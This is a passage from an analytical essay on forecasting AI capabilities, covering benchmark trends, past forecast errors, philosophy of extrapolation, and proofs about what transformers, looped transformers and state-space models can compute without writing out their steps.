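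Some of the acceleration could be an artifact of the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for models as tasks taking 30. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Models made the easier rise between GPT-4 and o1, so the jump in 2024 may look larger than it was. But this can't explain the later growth, because the horizon still doubled about every four months between o1, at 39 minutes, and Opus 4.5, at 289 minutes on the old tasks.

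Errors in human task-completion times affect the trend in time horizons less than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 2026 essay, *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no capability scale has equal intervals, so a steeper line need not mean faster progress. Forecasters can partly avoid this by predicting success on a specified task, such as breaking into a particular test network, instead of a position on a scale.

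### Where the two series stand in late 2026

Both series have become harder to interpret. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged the model "roughly on-trend", based partly on what it knew about earlier models and on a little extra information from Anthropic. When its tests are too easy, an evaluator has to rely on the trend even though the tests can no longer check it. The full title of the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

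That update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar gap. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its index, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met Epoch's standard for an employee when given Epoch's own work tasks.

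Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with task lengths that OpenAI and Google measured internally. At 80% success, horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps are a strong reason not to treat benchmark horizons as descriptions of ordinary work. They are weaker evidence against the trend, since METR's tasks are self-contained and the companies' tasks are not. Some cyberattacks may be more like METR's tasks than like office work, because the attacker can tell at once whether a step has succeeded.

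Another break may have begun in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, discussed a graph from the assessment with a trend of 29 points a year. dprkay thought that a large jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, would fit about as well. As in 2024, a jump and a faster slope look alike at first, and telling them apart requires results from later models.

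### FrontierMath

Extrapolating a trend does not help when every model scores near zero. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems with answers that software can check. All the models tested, including o1-preview, solved under 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of the hardest problems, expected them to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%.

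The jump was real, but OpenAI's reported score for o3 needs some care. Tao was talking about harder problems than most of those in the set, so the score is not an exact test of his prediction. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems, and it let o3 use a great deal of computation. The public version scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, which was still at least five times the best score from November 2024.

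The method had already changed when the mathematicians commented. A reasoning model was publicly available, and it had failed along with the other models. To expect o3's result, a forecaster would have had to know how far OpenAI could push the new kind of training, which the benchmark could not measure.

### What experts and superforecasters expected

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on several benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, the test of academic subjects, they predicted 57.1% and the actual score was 67.5%. They were too optimistic about a third benchmark, which tests whether models can recognize images that someone has altered to fool them.

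Google's Minerva set the record on the MATH benchmark. It was a transformer, like the previous best models, but Google trained it further on mathematical text, had it write out its working, and took the most common answer from many attempts. The forecasters had extrapolated from earlier results, none of which came from a model built and used this way.

The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events) in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. When the institute checked the answers in 2025, models had reached a MATH score to which superforecasters had given a 9% probability and specialists 21%. For the MMLU score, the probabilities were 7% and 25%. Both groups were further off on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median date for an AI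 gold medal was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030, but models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

The institute later asked experts when AI would match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The typical expert expected this after 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that o3 had reached that level in April 2025, within months of the survey. This is the closest case in the record to a forecast of a dangerous capability, and the error was at least five years. The experts may have misjudged existing models as much as future progress, since few of them could have seen a current model take such a test. They could have corrected that mistake by seeing a test result, without any theory of how models work.

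Resolved forecasts of cyber capability are harder to find. METR's time horizons pool cybersecurity tasks with others. The target date of the Cybench forecast by Pimpale and colleagues has passed, but developers have since reported scores with different harnesses and numbers of attempts, so a fair comparison would require repeating the procedure Pimpale and colleagues used.

Forecasters who expected very fast progress have also been wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably good arguments for a METR horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, had predicted a top score of 85% on a set of real programming problems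 by the end of August, but the actual top score was about 75%.

| Forecast | Date made | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score, June 2022 | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| Best MMLU score, June 2022 | 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
| AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad (superforecasters) | 2022 | 2035 | 2025 | Too late |
| AI matches top virologists on a test | Around the start of 2025 | After 2030 | April 2025 | Too late |
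| Best programming score, August 2025 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | 85% | About 75% | Too high |
| METR horizon, end of 2026 (Cotra) | January 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by November | Too low |

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. Most of these cases fit that claim, and the largest errors all underestimated progress. But there are few cases, and most concern mathematics and programming, where the new training worked best. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show how reliable its methods are. A forecaster can reasonably shift the experts' median forecast towards faster progress, but the record is too limited to show by how much.

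*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives older examples of the same error. Frey and Osborne argued in an influential 2013 economics paper that computers could do a task only if programmers could specify rules for every contingency. Deep learning disproved this within a decade. Economists then described AI as a cheap way of making predictions, which fitted the models of 2012 to 2019 but not those that write text and software. Erdil concludes that extrapolation works better for tasks that models can already do to some extent, and first-principles reasoning for tasks they cannot do at all.

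The cases above fit the first half of this rule fairly well. On task lengths, where models had a measurable record, the old trend was off by about a factor of two after a year. On FrontierMath, it gave no useful forecast. The second half of the rule has less support. Erdil's alternative starts from the computing power and learning time of the human brain and gives at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Nobody can score that forecast yet, so the failures of extrapolation do not show that his method would have done better.

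### Why some trends stay smooth

Several broader trends have continued through repeated changes of method. Genewein and colleagues report that computing power per dollar has grown at a steady rate for six decades. Algorithmic efficiency has improved steadily for about a decade, which they attribute mainly to many small changes adding up. The doubling time in METR's series stayed at about seven months from 2019 to early 2025, a period that includes both GPT-2 and the first reasoning models.

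Total progress can be predictable even when the effect of each change is not. Suppose developers try 100 changes a year, and each has a one in ten chance of making training 12% more efficient and otherwise does nothing. Usually between 7 and 13 of them work, which multiplies efficiency by 2.2 to 4.4, and typically by about three. A forecaster could predict next year's total quite well without understanding any of the changes, but could say only that any particular change will probably do nothing.

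The trend describes what the whole field will probably achieve by a certain date, and it gives a sensible first guess for a leading company's next model. But a developer planning a new architecture needs to know the effect of one particular change, and the trend does not show whether that design will do better or worse than others. The example also assumes that no single change dominates. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from LSTMs to transformers accounted for a disproportionate share of past gains, and a trend cannot be used to predict which new design will be the next exception.

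### The designs that changed little

Trend lines and people's memories both overrepresent the changes that worked. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis covered 149 models but fitted its trend only to the 17 that had set a record, so a new design that performed badly would have been left out of the fit. Reasoning models, Minerva and the transformer were all successful changes, and forecasters who study them may conclude that changes of method usually break trends.

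Many designs once looked like possible replacements for the transformer:

- Performer (2020) made attention cheaper, but in the tests by Tay and colleagues it improved less with size than the standard transformer.
- MLP-Mixer (2021) removed attention altogether.
- RetNet (July 2023), a recurrent design from Microsoft and Tsinghua University, described itself in its title as "A Successor to Transformer".
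- Mamba (December 2023) is now best known in hybrids, where developers combine its layers with attention.

No alternative architecture has displaced the transformer. The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on whether a transformer-like model will still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle, who bet that one would, looks very likely to win.

Nobody seems to have published a full count of such designs and what became of them. The nearest thing to a failure rate comes from a 2021 study in which Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested dozens of published transformer modifications in the same software. Most brought no meaningful improvement, even though the original papers had reported gains. An evaluator who knows only that someone has proposed a new architecture should therefore expect little to change.

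Evaluators usually hear about a design some time after it is first proposed. A company that plans to spend a large training budget on an unfamiliar architecture has probably already had good results with it at smaller sizes. It has also discarded many designs that failed, so the failure rate among published proposals overstates the chance that the remaining design will fail. The company may know how many candidates it tested and how often success at small scale lasted at larger scale. Outsiders would need those figures, including the failures, to estimate from past designs how likely the next one is to succeed.

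## When an explanation must replace comparison with past cases

Even a complete count of past designs, including failures, would help a forecaster only if they had some reason to expect the next design to behave like the past ones. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) argues that all reasoning from past cases depends on such a reason. He compares two inferences with the same logical form: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. Chemists safely rely on the first after measuring a few samples, but the second is weak.

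The two cases differ because samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, whereas "wax" names many different mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton calls the fact that supports an inference its material postulate, and he doubts that any general rule could replace it. A rule limiting generalization to "uniform" classes would not help, because nobody can say what "uniform" means without going back to particular facts about bismuth and wax. A material postulate can also have exceptions. Sulfur, for example, is an element but takes several forms with different melting points.

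A postulate supports an inference even if the person drawing the inference doesn't know the postulate, so a forecaster can be right for years without understanding why. But a forecaster who knows the postulate can try to check it. Chemists, for example, can check whether a substance is an element, whereas it is hard to judge how reliable "some, therefore all" is in general. Norton describes this as moving the risk from the form of the inference to a fact that people can investigate.

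Some philosophers doubt that good inferences always need such facts. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends Norton, cites Thomas Kelly's view that critics should look for cases where people reason well from experience without any local knowledge. Someone who knows only that a machine has worked a thousand times seems right to expect it to work again. This objection matters less for a new architecture, because the forecaster already knows that something has changed.

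### Transformers as bismuth and as wax

Observing one transformer is a good guide to others of the same size for some properties but not for others. Every 80-layer transformer has the same limit on how many layers information can cross before a token comes out, because that limit follows from the architecture. Loss is also fairly uniform if the developers used similar text and amounts of compute.

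Skill at hacking can vary among models with the same architecture, just as melting point varies among waxes. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 share an architecture but differ because of further training. A forecaster could narrow the class to transformers of one size with one kind of training, much as a chemist could replace "wax" with a single hydrocarbon.

For a new design, the forecaster has to ask which of the old supporting facts still hold. The 80-layer limit no longer holds once a developer adds loops, but the new model probably still picks up published chemistry from its training text. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have the same difficulty. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) points out that they have no clear principles for deciding which other models should share a mechanism found in one.

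### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists have long faced this problem when they use animals to learn about people. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined it in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. He uses "simple induction" to mean assuming that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott, who reviews the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least. The European exemption for models without "known" differences has a similar weakness.

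A stricter rule would allow the inference only if the same mechanism operates in both cases. But to know that rats and humans share a mechanism, a researcher seems to need to know already what the rat studies were meant to teach them about humans. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. A developer faces the same problem when trying to show that a planned looped model would carry out a long cyberattack in the same way a transformer does.

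Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in the case they can study, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter. They can often reduce the work further by comparing the two at a bottleneck, a late stage through which every effect on the outcome must pass, because earlier differences matter only if they show up there.

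His main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. Researchers had found that it caused cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species, but in the second phase only mice neutralized the poison very effectively. In rats' livers the poison bound to DNA and produced a characteristic mutation, which researchers also saw in human cells in the laboratory. They could therefore conclude, without giving people aflatoxin, that rats were a better guide than mice to its effects in humans.

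Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that Steel has not escaped the circle. The comparison needed studies of human metabolism and human cells, which they argue make the rat studies redundant. This goes too far because, as they note, the laboratory work on human blood samples did not measure clinical outcomes. The evidence linking damaged DNA to tumours came from the rats.

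Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, raises a more serious difficulty for forecasters. Predicting the effect of something new is harder than explaining an effect already observed, as in the aflatoxin case, where people had been exposed to the poison and some had developed cancer. Suppose giving out free bed nets has reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to know whether it would work in another. If nobody there has ever received a net, there are no statistics on whether people would hang the nets over their beds or use them for fishing. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately, for example by checking whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and asking people what they would do with a net.

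### A looped transformer, stage by stage

An evaluator could try Steel's method on a planned looped transformer, using the record of ordinary transformers in cyberattacks. In both designs, the model reads the instructions and the results so far, retrieves relevant details through attention, works out what to do, and writes a command for the harness to carry out. Reading, retrieval and the harness are much the same, so the designs are most likely to differ in how the model works out what to do, because the looped model can repeat its layers before it writes anything.

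The model can affect the network it is attacking only through its commands, so a test can focus on them. Developers could train small models of both designs with equal compute, give them records of half-finished attacks, and compare the next command each model writes. They would vary how many reasoning steps the correct command requires and prevent the models from writing those steps down. The transformers' record would remain a reasonable guide if the two designs did equally well at every number of steps, but it would no longer be enough for long attacks if the looped model's advantage grew with the number of steps.

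The method would still leave large gaps. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) explains that Steel's formal result concerns whether a cause raises the outcome at all, but an evaluator needs to know by how much. The result also assumes that no parts of the mechanism have opposing effects on the outcome. Looping may well violate this assumption, because a looped model usually stores fewer weights than a non-looped model with the same computation per token. It might reason through more steps but store less information about the software it is attacking.

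Checking the bottleneck for one danger may miss another. For example, comparing commands would reveal neither extra latent reasoning nor a drop in running costs that lets attackers make more attempts.

Steel describes a further problem, which he calls a structure-altering intervention. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Almost everyone gained at first, but landowners then had to harvest quickly between crops, so they rented machines and hired fewer labourers. An accurate account of the village before the project would not have been accurate afterwards. A new architecture can have a similar effect if developers change how they train models in response. An explanation drawn from small looped models would then fail for the large one because the large one was trained differently.

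### Erdil's two methods

Erdil also distinguishes between reasoning from the record and reasoning from causes, but he applies the distinction to the whole field of AI. The first method extrapolates from current capabilities and their rate of change. The second estimates how hard a task is from first principles, using factors such as the computing power of the human brain, the available training data, and the cost of telling a model whether it has succeeded.

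Erdil argues that the first method limits forecasters to considering tasks that AI can already do. As an example, he reproduces the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do. The table omits question answering, programming and mathematics, all of which seemed central by 2025. Erdil makes the same criticism of a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu based his estimate on the share of tasks exposed to language models, the share worth automating, and the savings on each. Erdil thinks the estimate is reasonable for better versions of existing models, but he expects AI to take on tasks that those models could not do at all.

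His own estimate starts from the fact that evolution produced the brain. He puts an upper limit of about 10⁴⁵ operations on the search needed to find a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Developers had used at most about 10³⁰, and he expects this total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the required amount is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, that growth covers three of the fifteen powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% in case his model is wrong, then argues that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

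The answer depends heavily on spreading the probability evenly over powers of ten, and no experiment supports that choice. The answer also applies to AI in general, so an evaluator with the plans for one looped model could use it to reject the claim that machines will never do some mental task, but not to estimate what that model will do. Erdil's reasoning about the order of progress is more useful. He expects AI to reach human level sooner in scientific reasoning than in perception and movement, for which evolution gave humans very efficient methods. If he is right, evaluators of biological risk should expect models to become good at planning experiments well before robots can carry them out.

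### The case for base rates

Many forecasters distrust explanations, and they have good evidence for doing so. Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, describes a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on decision making. After a year of work, the members privately estimated that they needed another one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight more years to finish the book. The expert had known the other teams' record but had still given an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's.

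Kahneman calls a forecast based on the details of a case the "inside view" and one based on similar cases the "outside view". The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported a related finding about political forecasting in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts who explained events through one big idea predicted worse than those who drew on many, and simple statistical extrapolation did better than either group.

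In medicine, trusting a convincing mechanism has led to deaths. After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats, which doctors associated with sudden death. Certain drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. Howick and colleagues describe a trial with 1,827 patients that tested this. Of the patients who took either of two such drugs, 4.5% died of cardiac arrest or an irregular heartbeat, compared with 1.2% of those who took a placebo. The drugs had set off another mechanism that nobody suspected. Evaluators know far less about neural networks than doctors knew about hearts, and an evaluator who traces a cyberattack through a model's layers could also miss a second mechanism.

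Theory has not been a reliable guide in deep learning either. Erdil uses Frey and Osborne's failed claim about programmers' rules to argue against extrapolation, but that claim was an explanation of how computers work. Researchers also find it easy to explain a result once they have it. For example, two research groups found that looping helps mixture-of-experts models but gave conflicting explanations. An evaluator who ignored all such explanations and predicted that each proposed replacement for the transformer would change little would have been right about most of them.

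But base rates depend on explanation too. Kahneman admits that the accuracy of the outside view in his story was a fluke, and recommends it only when the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. The other textbook teams made a good class because similar things delay all such projects, and Kahneman mentions divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies. In Norton's terms, these shared causes are the material postulate. The team needed a reason to think that it resembled the others, though not a detailed theory of its own future. Someone forecasting a new architecture needs a similar reason to compare it with earlier ones, but the new architecture may lack the causes they shared.

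Howick and colleagues themselves accept using mechanisms to identify when past results may not apply. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed a number of elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have weaker livers, so doctors could have seen that the trials were a poor guide for these patients, even without predicting how many would die. Similarly, an evaluator can often tell that a new design has made a comparison with past models unreliable without being able to say what the new model will do.

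### How an explanation earns weight

A forecaster should give weight to an explanation only if it rules out results that could easily have occurred. Norton discusses the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a hypothesis would be very unlikely to pass if it were false. If a lamp works again after someone replaces the bulb, the old bulb was almost certainly the problem, because few other faults would disappear at that moment.

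A forecaster could explain the benefit of looping by saying that extra passes let the model work through more dependent steps before it writes. From this, the forecaster could predict, before running the test, that a small looped model will gain more as the number of steps grows, gain almost nothing on simple recall, and lose most of its advantage on long problems when it makes fewer passes. "Looping lets the model think more deeply" is a worse explanation because it would fit almost any result.

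Suppose the forecaster thinks this explanation has a 20% chance of being right, and that all three predictions would come true 90% of the time if it is. If all three would come true only 10% of the time when the explanation is wrong, seeing them come true raises its probability to 69%. If they would come true 80% of the time when it is wrong, its probability rises to only 22%. A forecaster who finds the explanation after seeing the results will struggle to judge honestly how likely those results would be if it were wrong.

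Passing a test at small scale does not show what will happen at large scale. Howick and colleagues give the example of St John's wort, a herbal remedy. In the laboratory it increases the activity of enzymes that break down many steroids, but in a clinical study it did not lower levels of the steroids that researchers measured. Developers can lower the risk of extrapolating wrongly by testing models of several sizes and predicting how the looped model's advantage will change with size. An explanation that correctly predicts this change is a better basis for extrapolation than one that fits only the smallest models.

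*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, which examines the development of statins, concludes that extrapolation is more reliable when researchers show more directly that the mechanisms are similar. By that standard, a test of the stage that looping changes is better evidence than generally similar benchmark scores.

### Whether a design will come, and what it will do

Genewein and colleagues consider paradigm shifts and their effects nearly impossible to predict, which might seem to rule out explanatory forecasts of truly new designs. They expect such shifts to come when improving the current approach no longer yields progress, and nobody can yet describe what researchers will find at that point.

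Forecasting when a design will appear is a different problem from forecasting what it will do. The physicist Leo Szilard, who helped warn the United States government about nuclear weapons in 1939, understood chain reactions well enough to know what a bomb could do. But as the website If Anyone Builds It points out in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, he could not have said that the first one would be ready in six years. Similarly, an evaluator who has the plans for a new architecture doesn't need to predict when someone would invent it, and can examine its parts and train small versions to forecast what it will do.

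The pessimism of Genewein and colleagues is therefore most justified for designs that nobody has yet proposed. It is still partly justified after a developer has drawn up a plan, because a sufficiently strange design may work in ways that no current theory covers. They suggest studying the limits that apply to any intelligent system, which could at least narrow the range of possibilities.

### A test for choosing the method

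The following test combines these arguments, though none of their sources contains it in this form. The forecaster starts with one capability and asks what process produces it in earlier models. If the new design does not change that process, comparison with those models is enough. If it does, the forecaster needs an explanation of the change that has passed tests on small versions of the design. Without one, the forecast has to cover a wider range of outcomes.

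| Change in design | Capability | Does it affect the process? | Basis for the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster attention with identical outputs | Writing one exploit | No | Earlier transformers |
| Looping, with as many stored weights as before | Recalling published chemistry | Probably not | Earlier transformers, with a quick check |
| Looping | Long attacks with many dependent steps | Yes | Earlier transformers, adjusted by a tested explanation |
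| A state that runs through the whole conversation, with no tested account of its effects | Long attacks with many dependent steps | Yes | A wider range |

The test already requires some knowledge of the process, so it does not remove the need for explanation. But seeing that a change affects a process usually takes less knowledge than predicting the result. A forecaster who cannot tell whether a change affects the process should assume that it does, whereas simple induction would treat that ignorance as a reason to rely on the comparison.

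Base rates are still useful even when the process has changed. Kahneman recommends starting from the typical result for the class and adjusting it for what is special about the case. In the third row of the table, the forecaster would start from the transformers' record and adjust it only as far as the tested explanation justifies.

Suppose a forecaster uses the record of transformers to estimate that a proposed model will complete attacks that take an expert 8 hours, with a likely range of 4 to 16. The new design changes how the model plans, and nobody can explain how that will affect the attacks it can complete. The forecaster judges that the change could halve or double their length, and so widens the range to 2 to 32 hours. If the company requires stronger security whenever the likely range includes 24 hours, the model now needs it, even though the central estimate is still 8.

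A company may object that it would be paying for security against a danger that probably won't appear. It could reduce that cost by training the model in stages, testing it at each stage, and narrowing the forecast range as results come in. Howick and colleagues suggest a similar approach in medicine, where doctors without a good explanation of how a treatment works could introduce it slowly and adjust it according to what they observe.

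## What can be proved or calculated from the design alone

A forecaster usually has to test an explanation on small models before relying on it, but some explanations need no test because they follow from the architecture by proof or arithmetic. One example is the limit on how many layers information can cross before the model outputs a token. Researchers have used such facts to prove which problems a design can solve and to calculate how much reasoning a model could do without writing anything down.

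### Tracking a list of swaps

Much of this research uses one small task. Five numbered balls start in five places with matching numbers. A model reads a list of swaps, such as balls 1 and 3, then balls 3 and 5, then balls 4 and 2, and has to work out where ball 5 ends up. Here the answer is place 1. Making the first two swaps in the opposite order would put ball 5 in place 3, so the model has to take the order of the swaps into account.

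Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, show that following a chess game contains the same problem if the record gives only the start and end square of each move. Running a computer program can contain it too. An attacker would face a similar problem when they have to remember which account controls which machine and each command changes the answer.

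A person would probably apply the swaps one at a time, so 1,024 swaps would take 1,024 steps. A team could instead split the list into neighbouring pairs and work out the combined effect of every pair at the same time. They could then combine the 512 results in pairs, and so on. After 10 rounds they would have one rearrangement equivalent to the whole list. With this method, a list of n swaps takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so doubling the list adds only one round.

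### Circuit depth and three classes of problem

A circuit is a network of simple operations, called gates, in which the output of one gate can be an input to others. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If all gates can work at once, depth measures how long the circuit takes, however many gates it has. The pairing method gives a circuit for the swaps that has many gates but little depth.

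Theorists sort problems by the circuits or computers that can solve them, and three of their classes matter here:

- TC⁰ contains problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, which means no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Each gate can take any number of inputs and count them. Working out whether a light is on after a series of flips belongs here, because it only requires counting the flips.
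- NC¹ contains problems that circuits can solve with two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Tracking five balls is one of the hardest problems in this class. As *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains, researchers can convert any other state-tracking task in the class into one about rearranging five or more objects. (With four balls or fewer, the problem falls into TC⁰.)
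- P contains problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the input.

Most theorists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which would mean that no fixed-depth circuit of reasonable size can track the five balls through lists of every length. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, and the negative results below assume that they do.

### What a single forward pass cannot do

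One forward pass of a transformer is equivalent to a circuit in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal first proved this, and *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) restates it under the assumptions that the transformer has a fixed number of layers, its text is at most polynomially long, and the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no such transformer can track five balls through every list of swaps in one pass. This limit holds for all possible weights, so better data or longer training cannot remove it.

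A model that can't solve every list might still solve nearly all of them. A proof by He and colleagues rules this out for a version of the task in which each step is equivalent to an even number of swaps, which leaves 60 possible arrangements. On long enough lists, a fixed-depth transformer that writes no intermediate steps can do no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. If each step were a single swap, the transformer could eliminate half of the 120 possible arrangements by checking whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

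He and colleagues also trained small transformers to write down the arrangement after every step. These models made no mistakes on lists of up to 128 steps. When the written steps were replaced with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing.

### What writing the steps down adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that a transformer can track the balls through a list of swaps of any length if its chain of thought grows with the list. At each step, the model takes as input the last arrangement it wrote, and attention retrieves the next swap. One pass is deep enough to apply that swap, and the model then writes the new arrangement. A list of n swaps takes n + 1 written steps.

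The proof assumes an idealized form of attention, which divides all its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens, and a slightly more flexible version of the normalization step, which rescales a layer's inputs. Under these assumptions, transformers whose chains of thought can grow polynomially with the input's length solve exactly the problems in P. If the number of written steps grows only logarithmically, they are only slightly more powerful than transformers that write no intermediate steps.

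### What looping adds

A looped transformer can apply the pairing method without writing anything. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that a block of eight layers, followed by nine final layers, can handle n swaps if the model runs the block log₂ n times, rounded up. For 1,024 swaps, the model runs the block 10 times, so it computes 89 layers but stores weights for only 17. The theorem strictly concerns yes-or-no questions, such as whether ball 5 ends up where it started, and assumes the same idealized attention and a similar change to normalization.

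If every layer has its own weights, a transformer needs even fewer layers:

layers = 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5,

where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 60 layers are enough for 8,192 swaps and 120 layers for about 268 million. The earlier theorem about fixed depth is therefore little comfort to an evaluator. It shows that some list is too long for a 60-layer transformer, but that list has more than 8,000 swaps, and the model might track all the shorter ones without writing a word.

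Adding depth is also a more efficient way to gain this ability than adding width. If developers keep the number of layers fixed, the width has to grow faster than any polynomial for the model to solve problems outside TC⁰.

The pairing method works because anyone can combine two swaps without knowing where the balls were beforehand. Theorists believe that many problems in P have no such shortcut and can't be solved with a number of loops that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning a series of actions whose results are partly random. To solve the hardest cases of these problems, a model with few layers would have to write down its intermediate steps. A particular cyberattack may be much easier to plan than the hardest case, so the theorem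 doesn't show that a model would have to write out the plan.

### Why Mamba shares the transformer's limits

A state-space model keeps a running state, so someone might expect it to track the balls as easily as a person does. For S4 and Mamba, two widely used designs of this kind, Merrill and colleagues prove otherwise. Each of their layers updates its state by a rule of the form

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ,

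where hᵢ is the state after token i, xᵢ is the layer's input for that token, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are grids of numbers. In S4, A is the same for every token. In Mamba it can change, but it only scales each number in the state separately and never moves a value from one position to another. The restrictions that make parallel training possible also let a TC⁰ circuit compute the result of the whole series of updates, so the models have the same limit as transformers. The proof makes the same assumptions about precision and about TC⁰ and NC¹.

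Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function, such as a threshold, at every update. Nobody knows how to compress such a series of updates into a few parallel steps. A single layer of such a network can track the balls through a list of any length. Merrill and colleagues also found that a state-space model can track them if each token has its own unrestricted A.

In their experiments, a single layer of a recurrent network or of the modified state-space model learned to handle lists of every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers as the lists grew, although S4 and Mamba often needed fewer than transformers. A forecaster who classed Mamba as a recurrent network would therefore have expected Mamba to have an ability that its update rule excludes.

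| Design | Can it track n swaps for every n? | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a fixed number of layers | No | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, limited precision |
| The same, writing n + 1 steps | Yes | Idealized attention, flexible normalization |
| Looped transformer making about log₂ n passes | Yes | Idealized attention, flexible normalization |
| S4 or Mamba with a fixed number of layers | No | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, limited precision |
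| Recurrent network with a nonlinear update | Yes, with one layer | Limited precision is enough |

### What training finds

A "no" in this table applies to every model of that design, but a "yes" means only that suitable weights exist, and training might never find them.

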